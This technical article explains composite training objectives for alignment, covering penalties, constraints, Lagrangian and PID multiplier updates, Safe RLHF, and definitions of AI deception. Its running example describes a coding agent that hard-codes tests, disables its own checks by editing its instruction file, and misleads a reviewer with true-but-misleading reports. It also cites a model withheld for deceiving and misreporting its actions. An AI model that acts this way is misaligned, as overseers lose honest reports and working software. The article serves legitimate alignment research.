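# Composite objectives for alignment: adding penalties and cooperative constraints to an agent's reward

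## Composite objectives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. A composite objective is a training goal that combines the reward for doing the assigned job, called the task reward, with terms for how the agent does it. Some of these terms are penalties, which lower the score when the agent deceives, claims unjustified confidence, drifts away from the objective its designers intended, or changes itself in ways that make its later behaviour unstable. Other terms require the agent to cooperate with other agents and with the people who oversee it. All of these terms are meant to produce alignment, which means that the agent pursues what its designers want. A high task reward alone does not guarantee this.

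A composite objective is a design pattern; no established method goes by this name. Its parts come from fields that developed largely separately: constrained optimisation, which studies how to maximise one quantity while keeping others within limits; the training of language models for honesty; reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of answers; the theory of agents that can modify themselves; and research on corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. A result about one part may not hold for the combination.

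In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks without human help, after internal tests. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets obstacles (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI did not release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

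### How training changes a policy

At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. In a language model the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the neural network that gives every possible next token a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards,

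$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since the world and the policy both involve chance, training aims at the highest expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. For language models the sum is often trivial, because a single score arrives at the end of the whole answer.

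Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent acts, and training compares the return with a baseline, roughly what one would have expected in that situation. The difference is the advantage, *A*. Training then shifts the network's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

where π_θ(o | q) is the probability that the policy gives answer *o* to question *q*. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, answers with a negative one less so, and the size of the advantage sets the size of the push.

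The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual choice for language models, trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the current policy produces a group of answers, a reward function scores each of them, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

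$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer *i* receives the same advantage, and a clipping rule stops any single update from moving the probabilities too far. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions, and the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *MagicSelector* (2026) applies the method to agents that select software tools, with a joint reward that combines a ranking-quality score and a preference score.

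### A coding agent with four behaviours

As a running example, a company trains a coding agent to fix bugs, and an automated test suite gives the task reward, between 0 and 1. The agent can respond to a hard bug in four ways. The rewards are invented, and the last column gives each behaviour's advantage in a group with one answer of each kind, assuming every answer earns exactly its expected reward.

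| Behaviour | What the agent does | Expected task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries a real fix | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| B | Hard-codes the tests (writes code that returns exactly the outputs they look for) and claims a fix | 1.0 | +0.88 |
| C | Reports honestly that it failed | 0.1 | −1.55 |
| D | Edits its own instruction file to switch off checks, then does B | 1.0 | +0.88 |

Task reward alone ranks B and D first and gives no reason to prefer B to D, since it doesn't penalize switching off the checks. The number beside A is negative because A's reward of 0.6 is below the group's average of 0.675, so training on this group makes real attempts at a fix rarer. Early in training, when the agent has rarely tried hard-coding, most groups will contain only A and C. Their average will lie between 0.1 and 0.6, so training will reinforce A, and a developer who watched only this part of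 the run would see an agent learning to fix bugs. Real fixes will become rarer only once B and D are common enough to raise the average above 0.6.

### Why the task reward is only a proxy

The company wants working software and a true account of what the agent did. Tests don't measure either directly; they compare the program's outputs with expected outputs on a finite list of inputs. People use tests because passing them usually goes along with what the company wants. Everitt and Hutter, in a 2018 technical report that they later replaced with a paper on reward tampering, trace the problem with such measures to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their extreme case is an agent that short-circuits its own reward signal and gets the maximum score for behaviour its designers consider undesirable.

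Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also formalise the gap. They represent the agent's goal and the designer's preferences as two utility functions, rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between them. The expectation is over the histories that the agent's own policy brings about, so misalignment depends on the policy as well as the reward. In the coding example, the tests rank behaviours A and C as the company would, but differ from the company on B and D. A policy that never reaches B or D may therefore show little misalignment under the same reward that misleads a more capable one.

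An agent can earn reward by falsely claiming success whenever the scorer cannot tell the false claim from a true one. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) list misspecified rewards among the sources of deception and argue that many training regimes give more reward to a system that hides its objectives or capabilities.

One response is to choose a proxy that is harder to game. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems using only fixed rules for the reward, such as whether the final answer matched the known one, rather than learned reward models (neural networks that predict how good an answer is). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company avoided such models because it had found them open to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. But a fixed rule is still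 a proxy, and Behaviour B passes a rule-based check perfectly. There is also no comparably simple rule for whether an agent has described its own work truthfully.

### The general form

A composite objective leaves the proxy in place and adds terms for what it misses. In general form, training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[P_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C_j] \le d_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

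Here *R* is the task reward over a whole attempt. Each *P*ᵢ is a penalty term, a measured quantity such as a deception score, and its coefficient λᵢ sets how much task reward each unit cancels. At λ = 0.5, one unit cancels half a point. Each *C*ⱼ is a measured quantity that must stay at or below *d*ⱼ, however much task reward a violation would bring, whereas a policy can incur a penalty if it gains enough task reward to outweigh it. Multiplying the task reward and all the coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so a coefficient is meaningful only relative to the scale of the task reward.

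Designers add a deception penalty to stop an agent from leading its users or overseers to believe something false, such as that a bug is gone. A confidence penalty targets answers that the agent states with more certainty than its accuracy warrants. A drift penalty limits the policy's gradual shift, over many updates, towards goals nobody chose for it. A self-modification penalty discourages the agent from making destabilising changes to its own weights, code, memory, instructions or reward channel. Cooperative constraints are meant to stop the agent from resisting correction by its overseers or profiting at the expense of other agents.

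Developers already train on sums of this kind, mostly with simpler terms. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for correct answers to an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The full R1 model went through more stages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one stage used rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and language consistency, and a later one added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, once the model's reasoning was solid enough to make this feasible. In practice, then, developers also choose when to introduce each term, which the formula does not specify.

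GRPO's objective penalizes the current policy for diverging from a reference policy, an earlier version that the developers trust. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DeepSeek set β to 0.04. The standard practice in PPO was to subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts it from the objective instead, to keep the advantage calculation simple.

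The placement matters for other penalties too. A penalty inside the reward passes through the group comparison, where only differences between answers count. Suppose every answer in a group hard-codes the tests and a detector flags them all. Each answer loses the same amount, so the group average falls equally and the penalty cancels. *RePO* (2025) describes the general problem: when all the samples in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the training signal fades. This happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard, or when the policy's answers have become too alike. An alignment penalty can therefore steer the policy away from deception only on questions where the policy still sometimes produces an answer with a different score, and an agent that has settled firmly into B may no longer do so. Raising the coefficient does not help, because a larger constant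 penalty also cancels.

### How alignment penalties differ from reward shaping

Adding terms to a reward is an old practice in reinforcement learning, often for reasons unrelated to alignment. Reward shaping adds intermediate bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant goal that it would otherwise take very long to find, but the agent can learn to collect the bonuses instead of reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper that resolved this problem, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

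Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to every state, for instance a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the shaping reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is best with this term added is also best without it, and the other way round.

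A task with two states, Far and Near, and a finish shows how a bonus can reward an agent for delaying. Each move between Far and Near gives a reward of −1, and stepping from Near to the finish gives 100, so without discounting (γ = 1) the direct route from Far returns 99. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move from Far to Near raises that return to 102, but a round trip from Near to Far and back now returns −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, so the agent earns more the longer it shuttles before finishing. Replacing the bonus with the change in a potential Φ, set to 0 at Far, 3 at Near and 0 at the finish, removes this incentive. The move to Near still gains 3, but the move back loses 3, so the round trip returns −2, as it did originally. The last step now gives 100 − 3 = 97, and the direct route returns −1 + 3 + 97 = 99, the same as without shaping.

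The potentials of the intermediate states cancel in the same way along any path. If the potential is zero at the finish, shaping contributes a total of −Φ of the starting state. The agent's choices can't affect this total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning from a table of estimated action values makes exactly the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if Φ were added to its initial estimates. A good potential can shorten learning considerably, and a poor one can lengthen it.

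An alignment penalty has to change which policy is best, so it must give up this guarantee. All four behaviours of the coding agent begin in the same state, with the same bug, so a potential-based term would take the same amount off each and leave B and D ranked highest. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any addition that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal unless more is known about the environment. Designers of an alignment term partly want this, since "worse" means worse by the original reward, but the term may also change the optimal policy in ways they did not intend. For example, a bonus of 1 for every honest report of failure would raise C to 1.1, above B and D but also above A. Training would then favour an agent that gives up at once and truthfully says so.

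## Weighted penalties, hard constraints and strict priorities

Unlike a bonus for honest reports of failure, a penalty on deception does not reward the coding agent for giving up at once. The company still has to decide how to combine the penalty with the task reward. $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected task reward of a policy π, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost, which here is the share of its answers that hard-code the tests and claim a fix.

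The general form of a composite objective already allows two ways. A fixed weighted sum maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, with a coefficient λ that the developers set in advance, and a constraint maximises $J_R(\pi)$ while keeping $J_C(\pi)$ at or below a limit *d*. A third way is a strict priority, also called a lexicographic order, under which policy π beats policy π′ if

$$J_C(\pi) < J_C(\pi'), \quad \text{or} \quad J_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi') \ \text{ and } \ J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$$

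*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the order for any number of ranked rewards. The order compares two policies by the first reward on which they differ, however much they differ on lower-ranked rewards.

These rules can select different agents. Behaviour A (a real attempt) earns a reward of 0.6 with a cost of 0, B (hard-coding) earns 1.0 with a cost of 1, as does D, and C (an honest report of failure) earns 0.1 with a cost of 0. A weighted sum selects B if λ is below 0.4 and A if it is above. Under a constraint with *d* = 0.1, the best policy hard-codes one answer in ten and makes a real attempt at the rest, for an average reward of 0.64. It uses the whole allowance because each hard-coded answer earns 0.4 more than a real attempt. A strict priority on honesty selects A, because A and C both have zero cost and A has the higher task reward. But if a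 faulty detector gave A a cost of 0.02 and C a cost of 0.01, the strict priority would select C, although A earns six times as much.

### When no coefficient gives the right answer

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weighted sums are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their simplest example has one variable:

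$$\min_{x \in [0,\, \pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon$$

where ε lies between 0 and 1. As *x* grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the answer is the largest *x* that the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is about 0.524, where the cosine is 0.866.

The weighted version minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x* for some fixed *c* ≥ 0. Its second derivative, −cos *x* − *c* sin *x*, is negative inside the interval, so its minimum is at one end. The value is 1 at *x* = 0 and *c* at *x* = π/2. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible cosine. At *c* = 1 the two ends tie, so no coefficient gives *x* = 0.524.

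The only coefficient that makes the slope of the weighted objective zero at the constrained answer is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577 here. With that coefficient, the objective at the constrained answer is 0.866 + 0.577 × 0.5 = 1.155, which is its maximum. Because the objective is being minimized, this coefficient makes the desired answer the worst point in the interval.

This happens because the plot of cosine against sine is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve, with *c* setting the line's slope. On this curve, the last point of contact is always at one of the ends. In general, a weighted sum reaches only the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, which is the shape of a string pulled tight across the curve's dents. Convex problems have no dents, so the right coefficient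 recovers the constrained answer, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. Developers also can't easily check for a dent near their limit, because finding the curve there requires solving the constrained problem.

### The cost of tuning and the loss of a stated level

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, developers have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights to stay active, give or take one percentage point. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale, retraining each time, and got 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a coefficient of 0.221. The search took seven training runs, whereas they report that a constrained method can solve the problem in one. The experiment is weaker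 evidence that a bad coefficient hurts performance, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, even the one that removed far more weights than necessary.

A second experiment does show a loss. A classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients from 0 to 100 hit that target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75% with 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training hit the target with 84% accuracy for 15 of the same 20 values, used this time as step sizes. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good fixed coefficient, and their adaptive runs settled within that range, at 1.83.

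Their other objection is about accountability. If the company raises its limit on deceptive answers from 1% to 5%, anyone who reads the specification can see that it now accepts five times as much deception. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. Auditors can still measure how often the finished agent deceives, but they have no stated limit to hold the company to.

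Ramirez and colleagues don't object to penalties for soft preferences, or for proxies with no clear threshold. Deception is hard to classify this way, because a company may regard honesty as non-negotiable but have only a detector's score to measure it by, with no obvious place to set the limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, but point out that penalties have the same weakness.

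### The Lagrangian method

The adaptive method in the classifier experiment is the Lagrangian method, which turns the coefficient into a variable, the Lagrange multiplier. For the coding agent, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the inner minimisation can raise λ without bound and drive the policy's value to minus infinity. If a policy stays within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the task reward. The outer maximisation therefore selects the best policy that stays within the limit.

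In practice, training alternates between two small updates:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(J_R - \lambda J_C\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it, at a speed set by the step size η. An ordinary training step, with step size α, then updates the policy's parameters θ on the task reward minus the current penalty. Setting η to zero gives back the fixed weighted sum. In the digit and classifier experiments, the multiplier update increased training time by between 1.6% and 5.2%.

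Suppose the coding agent chooses only between A and B and hard-codes a share *p* of its answers. Its task reward is 0.6 + 0.4*p* and its cost is *p*, so the gradient of the penalized reward with respect to *p* is 0.4 − λ. The table starts from *p* = 0.5 with a cost limit of 0.1 and uses η = 0.5 and α = 1. The last two columns also correct the multiplier, as explained below.

| Round | λ, plain | Share hard-coded, plain | λ, with correction | Share hard-coded, with correction |
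|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.4125 | 0.1125 |

With the plain update, hard-coding first becomes more common because the multiplier λ is still too small to outweigh the 0.4 gain from hard-coding. λ adds up past violations, so it keeps rising in rounds 3 and 4, to about twice the size needed, even though the agent is already hard-coding less. It then falls by only 0.05 a round, because the agent can be at most 0.1 below the limit. Once λ drops below 0.4, hard-coding returns and the cycle repeats.

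Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the plain update as integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to how fast the error is changing. The three terms make a PID controller, or a PI controller if the derivative term is left out. The table's correction adds a proportional term, *p* − 0.1, to the running sum. This term raises λ at once while the violation is large and shrinks as the violation does, so in this example the distance to the limit halves every round. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to constrained training in general, treating the model's own training as a black box that takes multipliers and returns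 an updated model.

In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues found that with plain updates *x* either circled the constrained answer or got stuck at an end of the interval. With a strongly damped PI controller, *x* reached that answer at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. PI control is equivalent to adding a further penalty on the square of the violation, and a large enough penalty turns the top of the dome into a local minimum.

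The evidence from robot control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In its simulated car test, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, while the cost in the worst 1% of runs was at least 83 with PID and 64 without. On a robot arm task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

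### Constraints in reinforcement learning

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a limit on the policy's total or average cost.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduces a training method, RCPO, for problems of this kind. At each step the agent receives the penalised reward *r* − λ*c*. A network that predicts future penalised reward learns fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier λ changes slowest, so the policy can adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes again. RCPO adjusts λ according to the actual constraint, measured over whole attempts. Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges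 to a policy that meets the limit, provided that training can't get stuck at a policy that violates it. They don't prove that this is the best such policy.

"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots whose motors were supposed to average at most 25% of their maximum torque, and compared it with fixed penalty coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The effect of a given coefficient varied widely between robots. At 0.1, a running robot called HalfCheetah used only 13.9% of its torque but earned a reward of −0.4, while a humanoid robot still used 28.5%. With RCPO, HalfCheetah used 26.7% and earned 1,547. That slightly exceeded the limit, as did RCPO's results on two other robots. On a walking robot, the fixed coefficient of 0.1 met the limit and earned 824, compared with 592 for RCPO. The test also gave fixed coefficients a poor chance of doing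 well, because it tried none between 0.00001 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

RCPO and similar methods train a policy for a given multiplier and then adjust the multiplier, which reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum in the Lagrangian formula. The reversal can change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the constrained minimum is 0.866, but the reversed problem gives 0.5.

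Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Requiring exactly zero deception fails the second condition, because the share of deceptive answers can't go below zero.

The proof relies on the fact that policies may act at random. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, and its rewards and costs are averages too, so the trade-off curve has no dents. In the cosine example, choosing *x* by tossing a coin between 0 and π/2 gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, which closes the gap. But half the individual choices have a sine of 1 and break the limit.

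This does not rescue fixed weights, even though some multiplier now gives the right value. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, shows why with an agent that moves between a base and two other regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, but it cannot stay at the base for two steps in a row. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at each step.

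No weighted reward singles out this policy. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one region has the larger weight and it exceeds 1, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so this policy ties with all the others. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one often needs randomness.

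The coding agent has the same problem. At λ = 0.4, A, B and every mixture of them earn a penalised reward of 0.6. If the company trains the agent to completion after every multiplier update, with a step size of 0.3 and a limit of 0.1, training settles into a ten-round cycle. For nine rounds, λ falls from 0.66 to 0.42 and the agent never hard-codes. In the tenth, λ is 0.39 and it always does. The average hard-coding rate is exactly 10%, which meets the limit, but a developer who stops at the tenth round will release an agent that cheats on every bug.

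To fix this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes the multipliers as part of its input, and they keep updating the multipliers after deployment. The multipliers record how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements, and the agent switches its behaviour as they change. In a simulation with four regions, all 100 runs met every requirement. A company using this method would have to keep measuring the constrained behaviour after deployment, which for deception means running a detector on live answers.

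The KL penalty common in language-model training removes the ties. If the reference policy hard-codes half the time and β is 0.1, the single best policy under a fixed λ of about 0.62 is to hard-code one answer in ten. The developers would still have to find that λ, and it changes whenever β or the reference policy changes.

Real policies are also neural networks with limited flexibility. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is now the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies this error by 100. They acknowledge that many networks in use cannot imitate every policy because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best parameters.

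### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to language models trained on human feedback. Annotators compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model learned to score helpfulness, and a separate cost model learned to score harm.

The safety labels gave the cost a meaningful zero, with unsafe answers above it and safe ones below. A constraint needs such a reference point, and comparisons alone can't provide one because they show only which of two answers is worse. Dai and colleagues initially wanted to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead, which means very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

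Alpaca-7B, a small open model, went through three rounds of training. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The constraint can't explain the whole drop, since each round also used newly labelled data and the later rounds added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 isolates the constraint's effect better. Training neglected harmlessness at weights of 0.5 or less and helpfulness at weights of 5 or more. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than those from the adaptive multiplier.

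Later methods mostly change one part of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet its limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train three models.

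*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the cycling problem with a method whose final policy converges, not only the average over training. It notes that the problem loses its convenient mathematical structure once the policy is a neural network. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, but tests its algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters, a hundredth of Alpaca's size. It also caps the multiplier, so a violation could persist if it adds more reward than the largest allowed penalty removes.

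*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which does not necessarily have the problems of a fixed weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism because these methods penalize a model only for exceeding the limit, so the limit remains part of the objective.

### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate prove that a developer can almost never avoid these methods by building the constraint or priority into a scalar Markov reward, meaning a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Constraints and strict priorities are not equivalent to a weighted sum except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

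In the coding example, a strict priority on honesty fails because it ranks an agent that always reports failure above one that makes a real attempt 99% of the time and hard-codes the answer 1% of the time. The first earns 0.1 and never deceives, while the second earns 0.604. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if λ is at least 50.4, or above 500 if the second agent hard-codes one answer in a thousand. For any finite λ, a low enough rate of deception makes the weighted sum rank the second agent higher.

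The result is about the whole ranking of policies. Some reward can always make a particular policy the best, provided that the policy involves no randomness and does not change over time. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum already agrees with the strict priority that A is best. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank correctly the imperfect policies that training does find.

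They identify another kind of task that a scalar Markov reward typically cannot express, one that depends on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. An agent that never returns satisfies this instruction only if it always could have returned.

Developers who want a strict priority can train for it directly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise the first reward and then improve the second without reducing the first, and proves that they converge to policies that are optimal in this order. Nayebi's work on corrigibility instead separates the weights by gaps large enough to enforce the order. With either approach, a lower-ranked reward matters only among policies that tie on every higher-ranked reward. Detector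 scores are noisy and exact ties are rare, so a strict priority on a measured deception score could leave the task reward with almost no influence unless developers treat small differences as ties.

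## What counts as deception and how it can be measured

Every method for combining honesty with the task reward needs a number for how much the agent deceives. In the coding example, the company could simply count the answers that hard-code the expected test outputs and claim to have fixed the problem, but in real training somebody has to decide which answers are deceptive and build a procedure that recognises them.

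### Three definitions

The simplest definition counts a statement as deceptive if it contradicts the available facts. An evaluator can apply it with only a reference answer, without knowing what the speaker believed.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a belief-based definition, in which a lie is a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is made with the intent that a receiver accept it as true. The paper takes a language model's belief to be the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

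*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) proposes an intention-based definition that also considers the effect on the listener, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. A speaker deceives a target about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. The target believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. The speaker intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

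Their example is a game between a defender, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an attacker who wants to attack only a weak opponent. The defender gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker sees only the move, and attacks whenever the defender retreats. A weak defender therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for standing its ground. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and get 3 points. It stands its ground only to prevent the attack, and so deceives the attacker without making any statement.

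In an earlier survey also titled *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) likewise count a system as deceptive only if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

### Five reports on the same bug

Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that crashes on empty files. A reviewer decides whether to accept the work based on the agent's report. The agent gets reward if she accepts, but she would refuse if she knew the bug remained.

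| What the agent does and reports | Contradicts the facts | Contradicts its belief | Intentionally causes a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes the tests and reports "The bug is fixed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard-codes the tests and reports "All tests now pass" | No | No | Yes |
| Writes a real fix, overlooks a case where it fails, and reports "The bug is fixed" | Yes | No | No |
| Changes a line at random, which doesn't help, and reports "The bug is fixed" | Yes | No | Yes |
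| Thinks its fix failed, although it works, and reports "The bug is fixed" | No | Yes | No |

The report "All tests now pass" is true, and the agent knows it. A penalty on statements that are false, or that the agent believes are false, would therefore let the agent replace a lie with a misleading truth that has the same effect on the reviewer. Ren and colleagues' benchmark has this gap by design, since it covers explicit falsehoods but not deception by withholding information.

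A penalty for false statements also punishes honest mistakes, so it partly measures how much the agent knows. Across 27 models from 2025 or earlier, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. The penalty could therefore shrink from one model to the next while lying became more common.

An agent that changes a line of code at random has no settled belief about the bug, so what it says about the bug can't contradict one. The intention-based definition still covers this case, because it only requires that the speaker not hold the belief they induce in the listener. Penalizing unwarranted confidence is another way to discourage such claims.

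The last column depends on why the agent chose its words. If it would write "All tests now pass" even with acceptance guaranteed, it isn't writing this to win acceptance, so the report isn't deceptive in this sense. To check, the company would have to rerun the agent on a version of the task where acceptance is certain.

### Why intention is hard to label

Developers also need examples of deception that they can label with confidence, at least to check that a detector works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that developers lack such examples. They distinguish conditioned deception, which is a learned or instinctive response, from tactical deception, in which an agent acts in order to affect someone else's mind. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have meant to make its owner think it needed the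 toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened.

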